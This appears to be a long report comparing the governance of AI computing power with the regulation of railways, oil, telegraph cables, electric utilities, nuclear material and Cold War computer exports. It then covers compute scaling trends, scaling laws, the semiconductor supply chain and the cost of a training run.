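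Companies and regulators fought over every term in this formula. A company knows its own running costs better than any official. The value of its property is even harder to establish, because a railway's worth depends on the rates it may charge. Congress ordered the ICC to value every railway in 1913, and the work took about two decades. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that the formula can also reward waste, because a company whose allowed return is higher than its cost of raising money can profit from building more than it needs.

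Regulators may also come to serve the firms they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to press for the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). He argued that the commission satisfied the public, that its supervision was largely nominal, and that it would grow friendlier to the railways as it aged. In 1935 Congress extended the ICC's authority to road haulage, and established truckers used its licensing hearings to keep out new ones. Freight prices fell after Congress removed most of these controls in 1980.

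The historian Gabriel Kolko went further, arguing that railway managers had wanted federal regulation all along because it would stop their price wars. But capture explains at most part of the ICC's record, because the commission refused or cut several large rate increases between 1910 and 1917, when the railways' costs were rising. Some historians blame it for leaving the railways short of investment.

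### Standard Oil

Secret railway rebates also helped to build the most famous monopoly of the period. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about a tenth of American oil in 1871 and about 90% by 1879, mostly into kerosene for lamps. In 1872 he and a few other refiners, as the South Improvement Company, made a secret contract with three railways. The railways would charge 80 cents to carry a barrel of crude oil to Cleveland, but would refund members 40 cents on each of their own barrels and pay them another 40 cents on every barrel a competitor shipped. They would also tell members what competitors were shipping and where. In return, the refiners would divide their traffic among the three railways in fixed proportions, so that the railways could stop undercutting one another.

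Oil producers found out and refused to sell to the members, and Pennsylvania cancelled the company's charter before the scheme took effect. By then Rockefeller had bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland, many of whom expected the contract to ruin them. Standard kept getting ordinary rebates and later built a network of pipelines, which moved oil more cheaply than trains. In 1882 its owners put their shares in about 40 companies into a trust, the kind of arrangement that gave antitrust law its name, and nine trustees ran the companies as a single business.

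Rival refiners lost their businesses, and many oil producers had only one serious buyer. The harm to households is less clear. Kerosene prices fell by roughly two-thirds between 1870 and 1890, though cheap crude oil was partly responsible and competition might have lowered them further. The economist John McGee reviewed the trial record in 1958 and found that Standard usually bought its competitors. He found little support for the popular belief that it ruined them by selling below cost.

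The Supreme Court broke Standard into 34 companies in 1911. By then its share of refining had already fallen to about 64%, because new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had produced competitors such as Gulf and Texaco. Electric lamps were replacing kerosene, and cars were creating a market for petrol that Standard did not control to the same extent. The break-up worked slowly because every shareholder received a proportional stake in each of the 34 companies, so the same people owned all the supposed rivals. Congress had already dealt with the infrastructure directly in 1906, when it made interstate oil pipelines common carriers.

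### Telegraph cables and the All-Red Line

British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine telegraph cable by length in 1892 and still owned more than half in 1908, according to the historian Daniel Headrick. London had the investors, the cable factories and most of the ships that could lay and repair cable. British traders also dominated the supply of gutta-percha, the Southeast Asian tree latex that insulated the wires, and the empire provided islands for relay stations. In 1902 Britain completed the All-Red Line, a route around the world that came ashore only on British territory and was named for the colour of the empire on maps.

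Most users found the network very convenient but expensive. Other governments discovered the danger of relying on it in 1899, when Britain went to war with the Boer republics in South Africa and began censoring telegrams that passed through its station at Aden. French and German messages to their own colonies in Africa used the same cables. In a blog post that likens the cable network to AI, Reddy argues that Britain's power lay in decisions about routing, prices and censorship rather than in treaties. However, the International Telegraph Convention of 1875 did give Britain some legal justification. It opened the service to everyone but let any government stop messages or suspend the service altogether.

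France and Germany responded by subsidising their own cables. Germany opened one to New York via the Azores in 1900 and, with the Dutch, built a network in the Pacific. The United States got a line to the Philippines in 1903, but British investors secretly held half the company that owned it.

On 5 August 1914, a few hours after Britain declared war on Germany, the British cable ship *Alert* cut five German cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to use radio, which anyone could overhear, or borrow other countries' cables. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic cable to offer Mexico an alliance against the United States. The cable ran through London, where British codebreakers read the message. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war. German warships also cut British cables at one island in the Pacific and another in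 the Indian Ocean, but Britain had spare routes and repair ships and restored service within weeks.

Rival cables reduced Britain's share, but cheaper short-wave radio did more damage to the cable business. In 1926 and 1927 Guglielmo Marconi's company built radio links from Britain to Canada, Australia, South Africa and India for a fraction of what cables cost, and these soon took about half of the cable companies' traffic on those routes. The British government wanted to keep the cables because they were harder to intercept than radio, so in 1929 it arranged a merger that brought the radio business into the cable monopoly. The merged company became Cable and Wireless.

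### Electricity and the holding companies

Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882 with 59 customers. Direct current could reach only a few blocks, so small companies multiplied. Alternating current and large steam turbines then made it much cheaper to supply a whole region from a few big plants, and the companies merged. From 1907, states set up commissions to regulate the companies' rates. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity supply, had campaigned for state regulation since 1898, partly because he preferred it to competition or city ownership.

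In the 1920s Insull and others extended their control through holding companies, set up to own shares in other companies. These allowed an investor to control a large company with little money. Suppose a power company has raised $100 million, half of it from bonds and shares without votes. A holding company can control it with just over half of the voting shares, or about $25 million. If the holding company has raised its own money in the same way, an investor can control it with about $6 million, and another layer reduces the sum to less than $2 million. Some groups had ten layers. At their peak the 16 largest groups controlled more than three-quarters of American electricity generation, and by 1932 three groups controlled 45%.

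State commissions could not regulate the holding companies effectively. A local utility would buy engineering or management services from its parent company at an inflated price and report the bill as a running cost, which the rate formula then passed on to customers. *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, lists such dealings among the abuses that kept utilities from cutting their rates. The parent was usually in another state, beyond the commission's legal reach. Insull's companies operated in 32 states. The encyclopedia article *Public Utilities Holding Company Act* adds that the utility empires spent freely to influence newspapers and state and local governments.

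Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932, costing investors over $2 billion. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935, despite a lobbying campaign in which utilities sent thousands of telegrams in the names of people who had never seen them. The act generally limited each multistate holding company to one connected system and required it to seek the SEC's approval to issue securities or buy other utilities. The SEC had largely finished breaking up the layered holding companies by 1952. Regional monopolies survived, with state and federal agencies regulating their rates.

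Enforcement later weakened, which GAO's *The Force of the Public Utility Holding Company Act Has Been Greatly Reduced* (1977) attributes to changes in the SEC's own policies. The SEC decided in the early 1980s that the act had achieved its purpose and asked Congress to repeal it. Congress did so in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*.

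Rate regulation and the break-up did not bring electricity to people the companies had decided not to serve. In 1932 more than 80% of urban homes had electricity but only 11% of farms did, because utilities saw little profit in running wires to scattered houses. From 1935 a new federal agency, the Rural Electrification Administration, made low-interest loans to farmer-owned cooperatives, which could buy low-priced power from federal dams. About 35% of farms had electricity by 1941 and nearly 80% by 1950.

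### Why factories gained late

Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, two decades after the first power stations. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) summarises a 1990 article in which the economic historian Paul David tried to explain the delay. Factories had long driven their machines with belts from rotating shafts, all connected to one steam engine. At first owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. Giving each machine its own motor brought the big improvement. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this saved energy and, more importantly, let a factory produce more with the same equipment and workers.

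A factory with separate motors needed no heavy overhead shafts, so it could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order the work passed through them. It made no sense to redesign a factory this way while the old one still worked. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that manufacturing productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital together, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. In those ten years electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

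David and Wright attribute the surge to power prices and wages as well as motors. State-regulated utilities had cut their real prices sharply after 1914, and the holding companies had helped to finance the regional networks that made power cheap. Wages had risen by 50% to 70% relative to other prices after mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave employers a reason to reorganise work.

Newer research gives reason to doubt that the gains from electrification were slow. *Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, compares energy-intensive industries with others, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away, between 1890 and 1940. It finds that output per worker rose soon after electricity arrived and stayed higher. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, also finds that factories gained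 when they electrified, and attributes the delays to power lines and finance. It finds that average wages rose but labour's share of income fell.

These results are compatible with David's national figures if most factories were slow to electrify only because they lacked cheap power. But in David's account, an early supply of electricity brought little benefit until factories had been rebuilt around it, whereas the newer studies suggest that places with early access quickly gained an advantage.

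### Are AI companies like the railways?

In November 2026 the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, compared the hyperscalers with American railways in the Gilded Age, the decades of fast growth and political corruption after the Civil War. He starts from an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. An earlier draft, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the total at $8.2 trillion and gave these comparisons:

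| American investment boom | Years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centres (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

The AI figure is a projection that assumes companies will build all 200 gigawatts of capacity they have announced or planned. The estimate rose by a quarter between March and September. The comparison of scale is still reasonable, and so is Zuckerman's point that such costs limit competition. Students could start Facebook in a dormitory, but training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which excludes almost everyone.

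Zuckerman is also right that this much money buys political influence. Railway owners bribed politicians to tolerate their monopolies and could make land valuable or worthless by moving a station. He expects AI companies to gain a similar but less visible power over what people read and choose as AI becomes the main way to find information. They already employ lawyers and lobbyists to defend their use of other people's writing as training data. The Gilded Age shows that such influence can last for decades, but regulation isn't hopeless, since the ICC gained the power to set railway rates in 1906.

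The comparison is weaker for the period after a crash. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026) fears that AI will follow the railways from speculation to overbuilding and collapse. Railway investors lost their money in 1873, but farmers and manufacturers used the track for decades afterwards. Kshirsagar doubts that AI would leave anything comparable, because he puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years. After a bust, newcomers could not build a business on old chips while the hyperscalers ran new ones.

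That may be too pessimistic. Colossus 1, the data centre for which Anthropic agreed to pay so much in May 2026, had opened almost two years earlier, so ageing chips can still command a high price when computing power is scarce. They would be worth less in a bust, but Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about a third of the cost of an AI campus goes on buildings and power supply, which will outlast several generations of chips. Because chips age so quickly, today's owners must also keep buying new ones to hold their position, whereas a railway that owned the only route through a mountain pass could hold its position for a century at little further cost.

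Kshirsagar also argues that AI companies can capture more of the benefits of their technology than railways could. In his account, railways charged for freight by weight and distance, could not see which farms were most profitable and mostly stayed out of farming. AI companies face no limits on their prices, can see which of their customers' products succeed, and sell competing products themselves. He somewhat overstates the contrast. Railways charged more to carry valuable goods than cheap ones, and several owned coal mines until Congress restricted the practice in 1906. The South Improvement contract would have given its members the kind of information about competitors that worries him. He also treats Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive supplier and Anthropic as tied mainly to Amazon, but both developers now rent computing power from several owners.

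Unlike rail transport, computing power can come from a distant supplier. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that training can take place far from users, although some everyday uses need a nearby data centre for speed. A firm in Gilman, Illinois, can rent from any hyperscaler with spare capacity, whereas the town's grain merchants had to pay whatever the Wabash railway charged. This makes a local monopoly on compute unlikely, at least where the government lets customers buy freely.

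For foreign customers of AI computing power, telegraph cables are a better comparison than railways. Illinois could try to regulate a railway that ran through its territory, and Congress could step in where the state's powers fell short. Germany had no authority over the cables that Britain controlled, just as a country that rents computing power from American data centres has no authority over those centres.

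## Nuclear technology and computers, 1945 to 2010

After the Second World War the United States led the world in two new technologies, atomic energy and the electronic computer. It tried to keep both from the Soviet Union by controlling the uranium and processing plants needed for the bomb, and the chips and chipmaking equipment needed for computers. Today's export controls on AI chips, and proposals to track the chips after sale, borrow from both cases.

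### The Baruch Plan

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. To build a bomb, a state must either raise that share to around 90%, a process called enrichment, or make plutonium in a reactor. Both take large, expensive plants. In March 1946 a panel advising the US State Department, with Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all such plants and the uranium mines. The panel doubted that inspectors could police plants under national control. If the Authority alone could lawfully run them, any plant run by someone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

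Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman as negotiator, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called tight control of raw materials a "keystone" of the scheme. He also demanded swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council member able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

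Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss enforcement afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to change its position over the next six months. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan soon failed.

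*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. One was the order of the steps, since Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States gave up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Another reason was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the US government would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. Better diplomacy would probably not have helped, since Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and American officials wanted theirs to offset the Soviet army in Europe.

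Meanwhile the United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not exploit it quickly. Two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that nobody could monopolise the raw materials and that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies had helped, and so had uranium from mines in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Uranium is fairly common, and a government that doesn't care about cost can use low-grade ore.

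### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by 1964, and President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to prevent such a spread. Its text, published by UNODA, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

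All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear power and may take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it. The five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. Any member can leave at three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

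The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees removed one reason for allies to build a bomb, and American pressure stopped secret programmes in Taiwan and South Korea.

### How inspectors account for fissile material

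Safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, work like a bank audit. Each plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg should then have 520 kg. If inspectors find 518 kg, the missing 2 kg could be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as the amount from which a state could make one bomb.

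In a very large plant, measurement errors alone can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. A factory that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without the loss showing clearly in its accounts. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and tamper-evident devices, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. According to the IAEA, they carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

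Accounting can't reveal material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside the facilities they had been visiting. The IAEA then gained wider rights to information and access, but only in states that agree to an additional protocol. In 2025, the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at three places, and it could not tell whether the material was still outside safeguards. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. By early September inspectors had been back to the Bushehr power station, but Iran had sent no accounting reports since the attacks, according to the IAEA (2025).

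The agency cannot punish violators. It can report them to the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

### Arguments about its fairness

India has always refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it permanently divides countries according to whether they had tested a bomb by a certain date. Many of the treaty's members share this objection. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, giving up the chance to let it lapse if the five recognised nuclear states did not disarm. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that a statement that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession was cut from successive drafts at the May 2026 review conference, as was criticism of states that were expanding or modernising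 their arsenals. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that many non-nuclear states blamed the cuts on lobbying by the nuclear powers.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. The immediate dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned attacks by two nuclear-armed states on Iran's inspected facilities. The American delegate called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator" that had held the other members hostage. Both complaints have some basis, since the IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations, and accepting inspections did not protect Iranian sites from attack.

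The best defence of the NPT bargain is that non-nuclear states also benefit from one another's restraint. Brazil is safer if Argentina has no bomb, whatever the United States does. The world's nuclear arsenals have also shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000, although agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War contributed more to this than the NPT did. In May 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states that they could not assume others would keep their commitments if the five neglected their own.

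### CoCom and the Soviet computer industry

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export bans through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and almost all of NATO. Members agreed on lists of goods with military uses, and any member could veto an exception. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by a National Academies panel, says the aim was to deny technology to the Soviet bloc or at least delay its arrival.

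The Soviet bloc certainly lagged behind in computing. The main family of Soviet computers in the 1970s copied IBM's System/360, which had gone on sale in 1964, and the first copies appeared about seven years later. Soviet agents went to great trouble to buy newer machines through front companies, and in 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an advanced American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union. East Germany spent billions on making its own chips. By the late 1980s, its 256-kilobit memory chips cost more than 500 East German marks each to produce, while the same chip sold for about five West German marks on the world market.

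Some companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public in 1987 and weakened a campaign by American exporters for looser rules (Multinational Monitor, 1987). The exporters had a strong case on cost, since the 1987 panel estimated that the controls cost the United States 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The newspaper also reported that recent efforts had not significantly improved national security. The panel still considered controls appropriate if the allies applied them together.

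A second study in 1988 recommended lifting controls on mass-market computers and concentrating on supercomputers and chip factories. According to a news report archived by SAILDART (1988), it also recommended bringing Taiwan and South Korea into the system. CoCom closed in 1994, and a looser arrangement without a veto replaced it. The United States kept its own limits on fast computers but had to keep raising them as ordinary computers became much faster. In 1996 firms could sell civilian buyers in Russia or China a machine rated at up to 7,000 million operations a second without a licence. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million.

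Soviet institutions may have held back the country's computer industry more than export bans did. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, argues that the Soviet Union had plenty of scientific talent but the wrong institutions. In Silicon Valley, engineers moved between start-ups that were trying different ideas at the same time. In Zelenograd, its Soviet counterpart on the edge of Moscow, government officials decided what everyone worked on. Planners could run a factory that made a standard product, but when the technology was uncertain, they had no benchmark for judging the work.

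Frey does not discuss CoCom, a serious omission in an account of why Soviet computing failed. His comparison with Western Europe partly makes up for it, because France and Italy could buy American computers and chips freely and their state-led industries still fell behind. This suggests that institutions mattered a great deal, though CoCom must have made the Soviet position worse.

Frey is less convincing on AI. He cites language models' scores of only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, as evidence that larger models would not bring breakthroughs. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 76% on the original version in December 2024 by using far more computation per question. Frey may well be right that a country with poor institutions would waste a large supply of chips, but the Soviet case doesn't show that a country with good institutions can do without them.

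### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

The United States also had a trade dispute over chips with Japan, an ally. Between 1978 and 1986 Japanese firms raised their share of the market for DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, from under 30% to about 75%, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%. American chipmakers accused them of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. In September 1986 Japan agreed to monitor its exporters' costs and prices. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* explains that the deal also called for foreign firms to get 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

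President Reagan decided that Japan was not complying with the chip agreement and imposed $300 million of tariffs in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microchip Talks Generate Heat but Little Else*. Chip prices more than doubled in just over a year, partly because demand for computers was recovering. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. American computer makers, including IBM and Hewlett-Packard, organised against the price rules, and the two governments dropped them in 1991. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market passed 20% at the end of 1992.

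Most American firms had already left the DRAM business, so much of the extra profit went to the Japanese companies the agreement was meant to restrain. High prices also helped South Korea's Samsung, which became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s and now supplies memory for AI chips. Japan's lead in memory lasted little more than a decade. Frey adds that Japanese firms excelled at refining hardware but missed the shift to software, where American start-ups did best.

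### AI chips compared with uranium and Cold War computers

Like enriched uranium, AI chips are very hard to make. Only a few plants can produce either, so an inspector could in principle start at the factory and follow the product from there. In this respect chips are easier to control than uranium ore was in 1946, since TSMC and ASML have no rivals at the most advanced level. But just as a country could turn to low-grade ore, it can make weaker chips on older machines, with more waste, and use more of them.

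Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often object that AI is intangible software, which is a good argument against inspecting models but a poor one against counting chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists another objection, that the main powers agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but do not agree about AI. The paper points out that the first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors and were expanded later, so an AI agency could also start small. However, fear of the bomb was already widespread in 1946, and it did not produce an agreement then.

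The two technologies differ more in their civilian uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, so a stock enriched to 90% is suspicious in itself. No similar measurement distinguishes a chip that trains a dangerous model from one that chooses advertisements. Giving up the bomb also did little economic harm to most countries, whereas giving up advanced chips could hold back their hospitals, banks and factories. Countries that agreed to go without these chips would therefore want much more in return than NPT members received for going without the bomb.

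Nuclear material also stays useful for much longer than AI chips. Plutonium made in 1960 can still go into a bomb, so inspectors have to account for old stocks indefinitely. AI chips lose most of their value within years, so a ban on new sales hurts buyers sooner. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so any fixed limit on chips would need regular revision, as the computer limits of the 1990s did. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more warheads bring little benefit once a state can be sure of retaliating, while nobody has identified a similar point for AI.

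The largest difference between enriched uranium and a trained AI model is that the model can be copied. A thief with 25 kg of uranium-235 can make about one bomb and must steal more to make a second. Someone who steals a model can run as many copies as they have chips for. Control over chips could therefore limit how many copies a thief runs, but it could not recover the model.

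## How computing power became scarce and concentrated, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 AlexNet, a program built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won by a wide margin in ImageNet, an annual contest to identify objects in photographs. The researchers had trained it for five or six days on two Nvidia graphics cards, which were made for gaming and had sold for about $500 each. Ten years later, training a leading model took about a million times as much computation, and few organisations could pay for it. Supply could not easily keep up with demand, because several steps in making the chips each depended on no more than three companies.

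### Larger and larger training runs

AlexNet was a neural network, a kind of program that researchers had known for decades but had rarely trained on graphics chips. After the contest, these chips became the standard tool. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated how much computation was used to train AlexNet and later systems. Where possible, OpenAI's staff counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that graphics chips ran at a third of their theoretical maximum speed. For AlexNet the two methods gave almost the same answer, about 5 × 10^17 operations (a 5 followed by 17 zeros).

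Training AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took 300,000 times as much computing power as training AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years between 1959 and 2012. Better chips contributed, but most of the growth came about because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and their employers agreed to pay for them.

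OpenAI picked well-known results that used a lot of compute, so its trend describes the most compute-intensive projects, not typical research. Some important work needed very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used only about 15 times as much as AlexNet. Growth also slowed. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cited a later estimate that compute for the largest models had doubled roughly every ten months since 2015.

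### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave developers a way to predict what a larger training run would achieve. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. If a developer has enough data and chooses the best model size for its budget, then:

loss = (constant ÷ training compute)^0.05

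Ten times the compute lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The returns diminish steeply, but the relation held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute, so a company could estimate the improvement before paying for it. The formula did not show which tasks the model would learn to do. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to flatten eventually, since the loss cannot fall to zero.

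Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan's group had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. It had used the same training schedule for every model, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was. Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 models and found that, for the same increase in compute, size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run. Developers could now train better models with the chips they had, but this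 did not reduce the advantage of having more chips.

Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection first trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. Reflection believes this was one of the largest such runs by any developer of open models. The run produced over 100 million attempts at tasks. Producing these attempts is inference, so the boundary between training and inference is less clear than in 2020.

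### From lithography machine to AI chip

A chip factory starts with a disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines cover it with a thin film and a light-sensitive coating, then shine light through a patterned plate to copy the circuit onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, clean the wafer and flatten it. The factory repeats this for each layer, of which there can be dozens, and then cuts the wafer into chips. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) reports that making a chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings.

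They estimate that American firms contributed 39% of the industry's total value in 2019, firms from Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea 53%, and Chinese firms 6%. On those figures no single country controls the industry, but the totals hide individual stages with very few suppliers:

| Stage | Around 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | 1: ASML | 1: ASML |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | 3: TSMC, Samsung and Intel | The same 3, but TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips |
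| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The same 3 |
| Advanced packaging for leading AI chips | 1 main supplier: TSMC | 1 main supplier: TSMC |
| Chip design | 3 designers of leading graphics chips (Nvidia, AMD and Intel), plus Google and Amazon | 4 leading American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon |

Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* reports that American national laboratories pioneered the technology and Intel paid for much of the work, but a Dutch company, ASML, brought it to market. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on it. In October 2026 ASML warned that it would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2030, according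 to Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

Because TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, Nvidia could become the leading designer without building a factory. A new factory cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023, according to the AI Now Institute. The institute also put Samsung and Intel about a year behind TSMC. Developers could not easily use older chips instead, as the institute reported that the newest AI chips were 33 times as cost-effective as those made with much older methods.

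High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips. Packaging places these stacks beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon, with short, dense wiring between them. Both matter because a processor can't compute until it receives data. Nvidia's H100 could do more than six times as many operations a second as its predecessor, the A100, but could move data to and from memory only 1.65 times as fast.

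Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the main limit. By the second half of 2025 the four American designers were buying nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. Processors were easier to get, because AI chips took only about 11% of the most advanced wafers and their designers could outbid the makers of phones and laptops. A new chip designer therefore has to secure wafers, packaging and memory, and TSMC controls access to the first two.

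Nvidia's position also depends on software. In 2007 it released CUDA, which lets programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. AlexNet used it, and researchers then built years of tools on top of it, so moving to another company's chips meant rewriting code and learning a new system. Google avoided the problem by writing its own software for its own chips, which few other companies could afford to do.

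### What a training run costs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, about 2.6 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Each of its chips can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of the peak:

time on one chip = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

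The run would take about 7,900 years on one chip, or 29 days on 100,000 chips, and would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. The European Union's guidelines for estimating training compute use the same inputs: number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation (*Thomson*, 2026).

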